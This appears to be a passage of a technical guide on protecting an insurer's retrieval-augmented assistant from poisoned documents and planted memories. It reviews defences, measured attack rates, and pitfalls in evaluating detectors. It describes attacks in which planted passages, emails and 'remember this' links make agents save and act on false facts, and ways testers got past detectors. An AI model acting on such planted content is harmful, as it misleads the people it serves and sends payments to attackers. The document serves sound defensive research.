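RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. Short passages are quick to process, so ten separate runs don't take ten times as long. The keyword version didn't reduce accuracy on the open RealtimeQA questions, scoring 71% compared with 69% for the undefended system. The probability version scored 62%. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but lowered the certified accuracy, because there were fewer groups to outvote a bad one. Quality fell more on longer answers. For short biographies, Mistral-7B's quality score fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71.

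Separating the passages also makes it hard to answer questions that need more than one of them. If a handler asks how much a customer will receive, the repair price may be in one passage and the excess in another. In tests by Quan and colleagues, RobustRAG scored 55% to 57% on HotpotQA without an attack, while undefended systems scored 71% to 76%. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and defending each separately.

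### Choosing passages that agree

Reducing answers to keywords throws away much of what the passages contain. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model then reads the chosen passages together and answers as usual.

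For biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, this defence scored 80 without an attack, compared with 81 for the undefended system and 61 for RobustRAG. When the researchers put an injected instruction in the top-ranked passage, accuracy on Natural Questions was 60% with the defence and 31% without it. With ten passages, the defence added 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per question.

The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. It requires that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. The chance of choosing a planted passage then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, but the theorem gives no figure for ten passages. The theorem also assumes that a passage has the same effect alone as it does alongside others. An attacker could write one that leads the model to the right answer when read alone and to a wrong answer when read with other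 passages.

For larger searches, Shen and colleagues draw 20 small samples from 50 passages, favouring those with a high rank, and look for agreement among the resulting answers. In one test, a planted passage reached the final selection for 0.8% of questions when it ranked last and 61% when it ranked first. The method suits web search, where getting a page to the top is difficult, but is poorly suited to embedding search, because attackers write passages like PoisonedRAG's to rank high. The insurer should weight passages by who approved them instead. Shen and colleagues also suggest using the date of the last update as a sign of reliability in company documents, but a recent false update would then make a document seem more reliable.

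*PRA-RAG* (2026) also samples small sets of passages, but combines numerical representations of them instead of written answers. Its default test has one planted passage among eight, so here too a large majority of the passages are genuine.

### When a majority gives little protection

Many questions don't have a large majority of genuine documents supporting one answer. Shen and colleagues found that only 19% to 31% of the documents retrieved for their three sets of test questions contained the correct answer. A lead of three votes to none can survive the replacement of one document, but a lead of two to none could become a 1–1 tie.

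The insurer's position is often worse, since only one policy document may state an appeal deadline. One planted passage can tie with it, and two can outvote it. No way of counting votes can fix this, because votes don't show which document has authority. The system has to get that from the record of approved versions.

A majority of passages also means little if one attacker wrote them all. A garage could send six invoices with the same false price, or one long document that the indexing program splits into six passages. The insurer should group passages by owner and give each group one vote, as with websites that copy each other. RobustRAG can work with such groups, although Xiang and colleagues grouped passages that were next to each other in the ranking.

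Suppose ten passages come from four owners who all agree. If each owner gets one vote, the result is 4 to 0, which is safe against one dishonest owner but not two. Counting each passage as a vote would give 10 to 0 and overstate how safe the answer is. Counting by owner still depends on the owners being separate. An attacker can easily set up several websites, but posing as several garages that already have contracts with the insurer is much harder.

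A certificate shows that a few malicious passages can't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong, because even honest owners may have copied the same mistake or kept the same outdated deadline.

### Choosing a defence

The insurer should first ask how many independent sources a question is likely to have, then what a wrong answer would cost and how long the handler can wait.

| Example question | Independent sources | Cost of an error | Acceptable delay | Suitable defence |
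| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the appeal deadline under this policy? | One | High | Minutes | Answer only from the approved version, and have a person check it |
| Does this car model have a known brake fault? | Five or more | High | Several seconds | One vote per owner, with a minimum lead |
| How do garages usually repair this kind of damage? | Several | Moderate | A second or two | ReliabilityRAG, weighted by approval instead of rank |
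| How do I book a training course? | One or two | Low | Under a second | Sparse document attention, after fine-tuning |

For the brake question, the insurer has to decide how many dishonest owners the vote should withstand. To withstand two, the winner needs a lead of more than four votes, so at least five owners would have to agree. The insurer can run its list of 300 costly questions to see how often real sources reach that lead. If they rarely do, it can look for more sources or accept protection against only one dishonest owner.

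Combining defences can help, as it did with sparse document attention and RAGDefender, but a filter placed before a vote can invalidate the vote's guarantee, which assumes that each planted passage affects only one vote. A planted passage that makes the filter discard three genuine ones affects four votes. The insurer should either count the votes before filtering or remove passages only by rules that other passages can't influence, such as whether somebody approved the document.

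The assistant also needs a rule for votes that are too close. If it refuses to answer, an attacker who plants a single contradictory passage can block the answer to any question that requires five owners to agree. The assistant should instead show the handler the competing answers, with the owner and approval date of each source, and hold any payment that depends on the answer until a person has decided.

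## Controlling what an agent may remember

The insurer's assistant also relies on notes it has saved. Voting between sources rarely helps with these, because a detail such as a garage's bank account may appear in only one note.

### How a false note outlives its source

Suppose somebody posing as a garage emails a handler to announce a new bank account, and the handler asks the assistant to summarise the email. The false account number can then reach a payment in four steps:

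1. The assistant judges that the number will be useful later and writes a note.
2. The memory software stores the note and may merge it with older notes about the same garage.
3. Three weeks later, the handler asks the assistant to pay the garage, and the software retrieves the note.
4. The assistant acts on the note by entering the attacker's account number.

By then the session with the email is over and the handler may have deleted the email, but the note remains. If the note doesn't record its source, the assistant can't tell it apart from something the handler said.

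In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these stages separately. They hid text in documents to make an assistant save a false memory about its user, and tried 700 combinations of document and memory. GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the false memories designed to change an agent's actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. When a later task was on a related subject, the software retrieved the planted memory at least 94% of the time, and the retrieved memory influenced 60% to 89% of the tasks. The full attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, a range that was wide mostly because the models differed so much in what they saved.

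### What access the attacker needs

Some early attacks assumed that the attacker could write directly to the memory database, which a company can make difficult with ordinary passwords and permissions. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that an ordinary user account can be enough to add malicious entries if all users share one memory. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that save past requests with the reasoning behind each answer and reuse similar records as examples.

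In one test, the attacker asks a medical agent about patient A and falsely explains that A's data is now under patient B's number. The agent uses this explanation in its reasoning and saves the exchange to memory. The attacker repeats the request with less of the explanation each time, until the memory holds an ordinary question paired with the wrong reasoning. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent copies that reasoning and looks up patient B.

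Across three kinds of agent running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced a malicious record, and the agents followed the false reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' later questions. The tests used small memories. When the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in tests that swapped patients, but stayed above 80% in tests with medicines and shopping. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction. The malicious entry combines text that gets it retrieved with a command that steers the answer, much like the two parts of a PoisonedRAG passage.

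An attacker with no account can still write to memory through web pages, emails and files that the agent reads. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) gave a data-analysis agent a documentation file containing code. The agent ran the code, which built a memory of 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones that presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks, as methods that had worked before. For 12 ordinary requests, the software retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned. Srivastava and He didn't measure how often the agent then took the shortcut. The attack also depends on the agent running code from a stranger's file, which the insurer should forbid for other reasons too.

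Each of the insurer's handlers has a separate memory, so one handler can't use MINJA against another. Outside material is the more likely route.

### Promotional notes in real use

Ordinary businesses already try to plant notes in AI assistants' memories. In February 2026, Microsoft reported 50 different attempts by 31 companies to get assistants to remember them favourably. Its researchers found the attempts by reviewing 60 days of web addresses in email traffic. The companies used links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for the summary the reader expects and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the companies gave health or financial advice. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company needs almost no technical skill to add one to its website.

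Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time. Microsoft also says it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

These links can get past a defence that trusts whatever the user types, because the planted request arrives as the user's own message. The assistant should treat text from a link as outside material, even after the user presses "send". Microsoft also advises security teams to search email and chat logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A company can avoid that search by rewording its request, so users should also check their saved memories from time to time.

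### Routes from reading to remembering

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, June 2026) identified four routes by which outside text gets into an agent's memory. An agent may follow an explicit instruction to remember something, or it may save text because its developer told it to save anything useful. It may also save a summary when a session gets too long, or turn a completed task into a procedure for next time.

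The researchers built 3,240 test cases around these routes and ran them on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same language model. In the table, "saved" is the share of attempts that got into memory, and "used" is the share of saved entries that influenced a later session.

| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
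| An open command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim repeated until it enters the summary | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A false fact in ordinary wording | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A task that becomes a harmful procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

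Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The insurer can therefore reduce its risk by choosing an agent that looks up notes on demand, though such an agent will sometimes not look up a note it needs. Memory design also mattered in *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026), where all five memory systems could be poisoned but the effects varied widely.

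The best prompt-injection detector that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. The results come from a single language model. In many cases the researchers pasted in the harmful text and labelled it as outside data, so the rates might differ for real emails and web pages.

### Poisoning by email and a policy for saving

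In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested a route that matters directly to the insurer by sending office assistants emails and calendar invitations containing false or harmful information. The tests covered five memory designs, each on four language models, with 16 scenarios run five times each. About 98% of the planted material got into memory, and it changed the assistant's behaviour about 60% of the time. In the least vulnerable design, the assistant treats its memories as examples of past work, not as established facts.

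A detector based on GPT-5.4-mini flagged 85% of the attacker's messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request.

Their proposed defence, AM-Sentry, decides what to save and then checks notes again at retrieval. The saving policy has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model grades each proposed note from 0 to 1 on four points, and a program calculates

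U = 0.6 × future usefulness + 0.4 × reliability

V = type × (1 − origin)

and saves the note if U is above 0.4 and V, the measure of danger, is below 0.6. Type is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. Origin is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted email.

An instruction in an untrusted email has a V of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. A false address in the same email has a V of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model grades the address as essential but completely unreliable, U is 0.6 and the policy saves it. The middle level therefore can't keep out a false fact or address that looks useful, no matter how suspicious the sender is.

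At the strictest level, the model also checks whether a note could redirect messages or allow unauthorised actions, and a second model checks whether an attacker has manipulated the first. This level admitted an average of 15% of the planted notes on three of the language models, but 77% on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the check at retrieval cut the attack's overall success rate to below 12% on the three models and to 20% on Llama. The loss of usefulness was small. For one memory design, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely answers matched the correct ones generally fell by 0.01 to 0.04. But Torres and colleagues measured this on a simulated working week they had written themselves, and their attackers didn't know about the defence.

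### Notes that do harm only together or later

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests ten language models on 1,227 cases to find out what checks on individual notes miss. The cases have three levels. At the first level, a single note is openly harmful, such as one claiming that a company's software now runs at the attacker's address. At the second level, the attack is spread over several notes. One might mention that there are two systems, another that the new one is faster, and a third might give its address. At the third level, the notes do nothing until a certain task comes up, such as sending the monthly financial report.

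The table shows how often the poisoned memory produced the attacker's chosen behaviour.

| Defence | One openly harmful note | Harmful in combination | Harmful on a trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Preferring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Checking new notes for consistency | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| A mixture of defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

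Accuracy without an attack was about 94% in every row. Checking new notes worked best against openly harmful ones, and Gao and colleagues conclude that such checks have a structural blind spot for the other two levels. The evidence is stronger for combinations than for triggers. Their example of a trigger is an instruction to copy the monthly report to an outside address, which a careful reader would question immediately. The consistency check also reduced the success of trigger attacks by almost two-thirds.

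Combined attacks fail unless the software retrieves all their parts together. With checks on new notes in place, the parts got into memory but the software did not retrieve them all in 38.6% of cases. This probably explains why preferring reliable sources helped a lot at this level but little at the others.

### Controls when the agent saves a note

*The Price of Safety*, a 2026 study of the drawbacks of memory defences, groups them by whether they act when the agent writes a note, reads it or acts on it. At the writing stage, the insurer could have the assistant ask the handler to approve each note before saving it. This would expose promotional notes, which depend on going unnoticed. It would probably miss the false bank account, because the handler has just read the same email and has no reason to doubt it. It would also miss combined attacks whose parts look harmless. If the assistant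 proposed 20 notes a day to each of the 600 handlers, they would soon stop reading them. The insurer should therefore require approval only for notes that come from outside and mention money, contact details or deadlines.

It is easier to tell the model not to save anything from outside documents, but how much this helps depends on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues used a program to refine such an instruction. With it, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of false preferences and beliefs, down from 95%, but attacks adapted to the defence raised the share to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either case.

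A label recording each note's source is more useful because other controls can depend on it. The memory software has to keep the label, since an agent that summarises an email may write the summary as if the user had said it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore bases permission for risky actions on the platform's own records and ignores how the note describes its source. Labels also let the company later find notes that came from a bad source, as the section on tracing poison explains.

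*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared showing labels to the model with having software enforce them. Six current models worked through 60 simulated sessions of office tasks, and Motwani planted 150 items per model. When enforcing the labels, the software blocked any payment or data transfer that relied on an outside note until the user confirmed it. The table gives the attack success rates.

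| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the models the labels was nearly enough to protect four of them. The insurer can't assume that its model, or the next version of it, will behave the same way, so it should enforce the labels in software. The planted texts were simple and weren't tailored to the defence, so a skilled attacker might do better. Labels also fail when the recorded source is wrong, as when an attacker writes from a colleague's stolen account or a link fills in the user's message.

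Keeping instructions apart from facts stops a stranger's email from setting a standing rule, such as copying every letter to an outside address. The insurer could accept standing rules only from a settings page that the handler fills in. Handlers would then have to enter colleagues' genuine rules by hand. This control doesn't stop false facts, which work better than instructions against most current models. In Motwani's tests without defenses, planted instructions succeeded on only two of the six models, while false values for details the user had never given succeeded 44% to 100% of the time on five of them.

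A record of how the agent solved a past task is harder to classify because it contains no command, yet the agent copies it. Srivastava and He suggest having the agent sign each record after completing the task and checking the result. A signature would keep out records that a stranger's file adds to the store. It might not stop the MINJA attack, in which the agent produces the bad record itself and could sign it like any other.

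### Controls in the store and at retrieval

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. It doesn't protect the handler who opened the email, and it also means each assistant has to learn the same things separately. If a fact would help all 600 handlers, the insurer can put it through the review for its retrieval collection instead of sharing it through memory.

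The software also has to keep trusted and untrusted notes apart when it tidies the memory. When Motwani showed labels without this rule, the software merged users' answers with outside notes, and the merged notes got the "untrusted" label and an expiry date. The careful models then asked users for the same details again. Of the 155 times Gemini had to involve the user, 80 were about something the user had already provided.

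Expiry limits how long a planted note stays in memory. It doesn't stop the agent from using the note the next day, and the attacker can send another email after the first note is deleted. Expiry also removes good information. Motwani deleted untrusted notes after 20 sessions, and with the full defence, the share of requests for which the agent lacked a needed detail rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. The insurer could set the limit by subject, keeping a garage's opening hours longer than a repair price.

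*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) found that using source labels to rank notes at retrieval can hide the correct answer. The study added plain false statements, such as a wrong number of music playlists, to a standard test of agent memory. These statements made up 1.2% of the entries and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that was good at finding injected instructions stopped none of the 360 false statements.

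A small ranking penalty on notes from untrusted sources had no measurable effect. A larger one raised accuracy to 70% when most of the untrusted notes were harmless, but accuracy fell to 4% when the correct answers came from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved notes may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't built this. For the insurer, whose prices and invoices nearly all come from outside, restricting how untrusted notes can be used makes more sense than ranking them lower.

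### Fresh authority before the agent acts

Under this control, a saved note never counts as permission to pay money, send data or change a record. The user has to confirm the specific detail before the agent acts, as in Motwani's enforced tests. The control works whether the false note was open, part of a combination or waiting for a trigger, provided the software identifies the final action as risky and the note as coming from outside.

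With no attacker present and no defence, the six models completed 89% to 100% of requests correctly without involving the user. With enforcement, all six completed 86%, because the tasks involved 15 legitimate facts from outside, and each required one exchange with the user the first time it mattered. These exchanges affected about 14% of the 105 requests. After each exchange, the software treated the fact as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many new outside facts the agent needs, not on how many requests it handles. A handler who deals with ten new garages a month would confirm about ten bank accounts, however many payments followed.

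The control fails if people approve without checking. In the tests with Llama, the attack succeeded 4.7% of the time when the simulated user approved one in ten bad requests, and 15.3% when the user approved half. Real handlers may do worse, because they might check an account number only against the attacker's email. The confirmation should show the old number beside the new one, and the handler should call the garage on a phone number already on file.

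Drafts need attention too. When only untrusted notes were available, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never used them to carry out an action in 275 cases, but it used them in 74 of 156 drafts. Motwani didn't count a false value in a draft as a successful attack. The insurer's assistant mostly writes drafts, so it should mark every detail that comes from an unconfirmed note. The insurer could adopt these rules:

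| Type of note | Who may create it | When it expires | What it may affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred style or layout | The handler | When the handler changes it | Wording of drafts |
| Standing rule | The handler, through the settings page | After a year, unless renewed | Tasks the rule names |
| Price, contact or bank detail from outside | The assistant, with a source label | After 90 days, unless confirmed | Marked drafts; payments only after confirmation |
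| Method used on an earlier claim | The assistant, after a supervisor's approval | After a year | Similar claims by the same handler |

None of these confirmations would catch a biased recommendation, which is what the companies in Microsoft's report wanted. If a handler asks which garage is best, the assistant makes no payment and sends no data, so the software has nothing to block. For such questions, the assistant should leave out notes from outside sources, or list the notes it used so the handler can see whether any came from the garage it recommends.

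## Testing whether the defences work

The insurer now has approval rules for documents, votes between sources and labels on its assistant's notes. To find out whether they work, it has to attack a separate copy of its system, so that no test poison reaches a real claim. It also has to measure how each defence affects the assistant when nobody is attacking, because a filter can stop attacks and still make the assistant worse.

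### A test in four stages

1. Fix the attacker's access and budget. The insurer writes down which stores the attacker can write to, how many documents they can add, what they know and how often they can question the assistant. For example, a garage might be able to send five invoices and download the same public encoder, but not see the assistant's answers. The insurer also chooses the questions, the wrong answers and the rule for counting a success before it sees any results.
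2. Measure the clean system. It runs the questions on the unpoisoned collection, first without the defence and then with it.
3. Attack. It adds the poisoned documents and runs the same questions again without and with the defence, changing nothing else.
4. Let the attacker adapt. Testers get the defence's code and settings and a fixed number of attempts to get past it. The insurer then runs their new documents on the undefended system too, since a change that fools a filter may also weaken the attack.

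| What to record | How to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Attack success | Share of all attacked questions for which the assistant gives the attacker's answer as its own |
| Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers on the clean collection, with and without the defence |
| Wrongful refusals | Share of clean questions that the assistant could have answered but refused |
| Delay | Typical time per answer, and the time of the slowest 5% |
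| Uncertainty | A range for each of these numbers |

If none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation as for the backdoor scanner's false alarms. With the insurer's list of 300 costly questions, the limit would be 1%. Questions that share planted documents are not independent, so they lower the limit less.

### Defences that introduce wrong answers

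In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) saved four answers to each question, with and without poisoning and with and without a defence, so they could see which answers a defence changed. They used the poisoned passages from PoisonedRAG, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The system retrieved five passages per question.

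They tested adapted versions of three defences. The first, TrustRAG, removes suspicious passages and has the model resolve conflicts between the remaining passages and what it learned in training. The second, a keyword vote, comes from RobustRAG, and the third is just a warning in the prompt about unreliable evidence. The table shows how many HotpotQA answers out of 100 contained the attacker's answer.

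| Defence | Planted passages per question | Without defence | Prevented | Introduced | With defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrustRAG | 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 96 | 65 | 1 | 32 |
| Keyword vote | 1 | 60 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1 | 60 | 7 | 19 | 72 |

A supplier who counted only prevented answers could advertise that TrustRAG stops a third of single-passage attacks, although the total number of answers containing the attacker's words was 60 with or without it. Subtracting the clean result can also mislead. On the clean collection, TrustRAG raised the number of such answers from 17 to 29, so the apparent effect of the poison fell from 60 − 17 = 43 to 60 − 29 = 31. That 12-point drop comes entirely from worse answers on clean data.

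Searching for the attacker's words is also a crude way to count successful attacks. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers that TrustRAG had changed in the single-passage test. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases where TrustRAG appeared to stop an attack from succeeding, but only 6 of the 20 where it appeared to make one succeed. In the other 14, the assistant mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

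A language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. By this measure, TrustRAG cut successful single-passage attacks on HotpotQA from 35 to 11, while the warning in the prompt raised them to 61. The choice of measure also changed the ranking on Natural Questions. The keyword vote allowed fewer successful attacks than TrustRAG when a program searched for the words (42 against 46), but more when the model judged endorsement (20 against 7).

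The judge also has limits. In a check of 100 outputs, chosen to include many difficult ones, it gave a definite verdict on endorsement for 69 answers and matched people's verdicts on 64 of them, but it marked another 26 as uncertain. It also gave no clear verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, so it remains unclear whether TrustRAG keeps the assistant useful.

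A tester should save the full text of every answer. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of the keyword vote's answers, so it counted 23 and 26 successful attacks on HotpotQA instead of 60 and 91. They could correct the error without repeating the experiment because they still had the complete outputs.

How well a defence works also depends on the number of planted passages. One detector looked for an unusual gap between the passages' retrieval scores, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean questions. With one planted passage per question, it caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA. With five, it caught none of 96, because the planted passages filled all five retrieval places and left no clean passage to compare them with. The insurer should therefore test its defences against both small and large numbers of planted passages.

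### Shortcuts in the test data

A detector can also do well because the test poison has an obvious feature that a real attacker could leave out. PoisonedRAG's published program copies the target question to the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted this question and changed nothing else. In a collection of about 24,000 documents, the search still returned 93% of the planted passages. A filter called RAGuard missed 76% of the poison, up from 19% before the deletion. (This filter is unrelated to the RAGuard system in the section on answering.)

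A detector can also use length as a shortcut. In a medical collection, the planted passages were so much shorter than the clean documents that a detector measuring only length caught them all with no false alarms.

Kumar and Sahaym looked for such shortcuts in 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight used poison that contained the question, and five used poison that stood out by its length or repetition. They couldn't tell for six of the evaluations from what the researchers had published. Twelve of the 21 didn't report a false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use.

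A tester can check for both shortcuts before running any defence:

- Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include the target question word for word.
- Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose length falls within the middle 90% of clean lengths.

If containment is 100% or length overlap is low, near-perfect detection doesn't show that the detector can recognise anything beyond those giveaways. The two measures are more informative about a test set than about a particular defence. In Kumar and Sahaym's own data, they gave the wrong indication for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. Normal values don't guarantee a fair test either, because the poison may have some other giveaway. For instance, TrustRAG and RAGDefender still removed most of the poison after the question was deleted from it, probably because the five poisoned passages for each question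 resembled one another.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

A detector usually gives each passage a score, and the system blocks any passage that scores above a threshold set by the operator. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

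AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can be perfect even when the detector catches nothing. Suppose clean passages score 0.1, poisoned ones score 0.9, and the system blocks anything above 0.5. If the attacker rewrites the poisoned passages so that they score 0.3, they still rank above the clean ones and the AUROC is still 1, but the system lets them all through.

Something similar happened to a detector that Kumar and Sahaym had trained. They padded the medical poison to a normal length with shuffled words from clean documents. The detector's AUROC was still 0.953, but at its usual threshold it missed 98.6% of the poison, and 94% of the planted passages reached the language model. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false positives, it would have missed 32%.

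The detector had learned to treat short passages as suspicious. When the researchers retrained it without information about length, it missed only 2.6% of the padded poisoned passages. When they removed both the question and the difference in length, the AUROC fell to 0.503, about what guessing would give, so a different threshold wouldn't help. However, the search returned only 18% of the passages planted in that attack.

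Thresholds can also produce more false alarms than intended. One outlier detector, set to flag 1% of clean passages, flagged about 10% in these tests. A method that checks passages for contradictions flagged 42%. It also took more than seven seconds per question on an ordinary processor, while RAGDefender took about 0.02 seconds. Each result comes from only 40 test questions per collection, and most of the defences were the researchers' own reconstructions.

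### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if poison is rare enough. The share of its flags that are correct is

(detection rate × poisoned passages) ÷ (detection rate × poisoned passages + false positive rate × clean passages)

Take a detector that catches all poison and has a false positive rate of 1%. An attacker adds five passages to the Natural Questions collection, which has 2,681,468 clean ones. The detector flags the five, along with

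0.01 × 2,681,468 ≈ 26,800 clean passages.

About one flag in 5,400 is correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 536,000.

The result changes if the detector checks only the passages the search returns. Suppose the search returns ten passages for an attacked question, five of them poisoned. Across 20 such questions, the detector would on average flag all 100 poisoned passages and one clean one, so 99% of its flags would be correct.

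Most questions are not under attack. If the insurer's handlers ask 12,000 questions a day and each question retrieves ten passages, the detector checks 120,000 passages. If ten of those questions each retrieve five poisoned passages, the detector flags all 50 poisoned passages and about 1,200 clean ones, so only 4% of the day's flags are correct.

How much harm the false flags do depends on what the system does next. Dropping one clean passage out of ten often makes no difference. If the assistant instead refuses to answer whenever any passage has a flag, and false alarms are independent, it will refuse

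1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of clean questions, or about 1,150 a day.

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a real detector, has the same difficulty. It flags groups of three or more documents that are all unusually similar to each other. On Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged about 48,000 documents, a false positive rate of 1.8%. Deleting the flagged documents hardly affected the usefulness of the systems tested, because other documents contained the same information. The insurer couldn't count on the information in its policy documents being repeated elsewhere.

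### Attackers who know the defence

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence and then defeated it. The first layer checks documents on entry, the second ranks retrieved passages by trust, and the third compares the answers of three language models. Against PoisonedRAG on the full Natural Questions collection, the defence cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%.

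The researchers then left out the copied question and gave each poisoned document a plausible title. All 500 documents they tested passed the entry check. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with the defence and 56% without it. The test needed a new undefended figure because the new documents were less effective than the original ones. A tester who compared 62% with the original 79% would wrongly conclude that the defence still helped.

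The other layers couldn't make up for the failed entry check because they relied on the same retrieved passages. The three language models came from different companies, but they received the same poisoned passages and often gave the same wrong answer. Mohanty and colleagues had expected the defence to work as long as fewer than half of the retrieved passages were poisoned, but the measured limit on Natural Questions was 21%.

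An adaptive test needs a limit on attempts, or its result will mainly reflect how long the testers kept trying. Kumar and Sahaym allowed up to 500 queries per document against their own detector, and 97.7% of the poisoned documents got past it. The insurer could base its own limit on how many attempts a real garage could make before somebody noticed.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of defences for RAG, including defences of privacy and copyright. It contrasts a detector that caught every attack in a non-adaptive test, where attacks weren't tailored to evade it, with document detectors that attacks caused to miss up to about 96% of poison. The first detector had a false positive rate of 1.5%. The comparison shows how widely results can vary, but because it involves different detectors, it doesn't measure how adaptation affects any one of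 them.

The 96% figure comes from Jin and colleagues, whose results varied widely. Against a version of PoisonedRAG tuned to the encoder but not to the detectors, CleanBase missed 73% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions, and an older detector, DataSentinel, missed 99%. In separate tests, attackers could largely evade CleanBase by using fewer or less similar documents, although their attacks then succeeded less often.

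Of the 118 studies, 108 reported that their defence improved protection. Liu and colleagues had little concern about the adaptive testing in only 48 studies, and serious concern about the treatment of uncertainty in 72. The researchers testing a defence had almost always developed it themselves. Only 11 studies let the attacker ask several questions and learn from the replies. In the survey's own experiment on leaked information, one question recovered 3% of the hidden facts and three recovered 48%.

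### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

A shared benchmark removes some of these differences. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks against seven defences, using 100 questions for each type of attack and usually GPT-4o-mini as the model. The table shows some of the results on Natural Questions, with the attack success rate first and the share of correct answers second.

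| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | Injected instruction to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% | 85% / 15% |
| Rewording the question | 62% / 25% | 83% / 4% | 88% / 11% |
| Perplexity filter | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 85% / 15% |
| InstructRAG | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% | 7% / 79% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% | 8% / 78% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% | 53% / 42% |
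| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% | 1% / 75% |

InstructRAG has the model reason about which passages to trust, and AstuteRAG compares the passages with what the model learned in training. Both stopped most forced refusals but did much less against false facts. RobustRAG was better against false facts than against forced refusals. Averaging the results for the two attacks would hide these differences. The remaining defence, a filter based on the length of embeddings, did about as badly as the perplexity filter.

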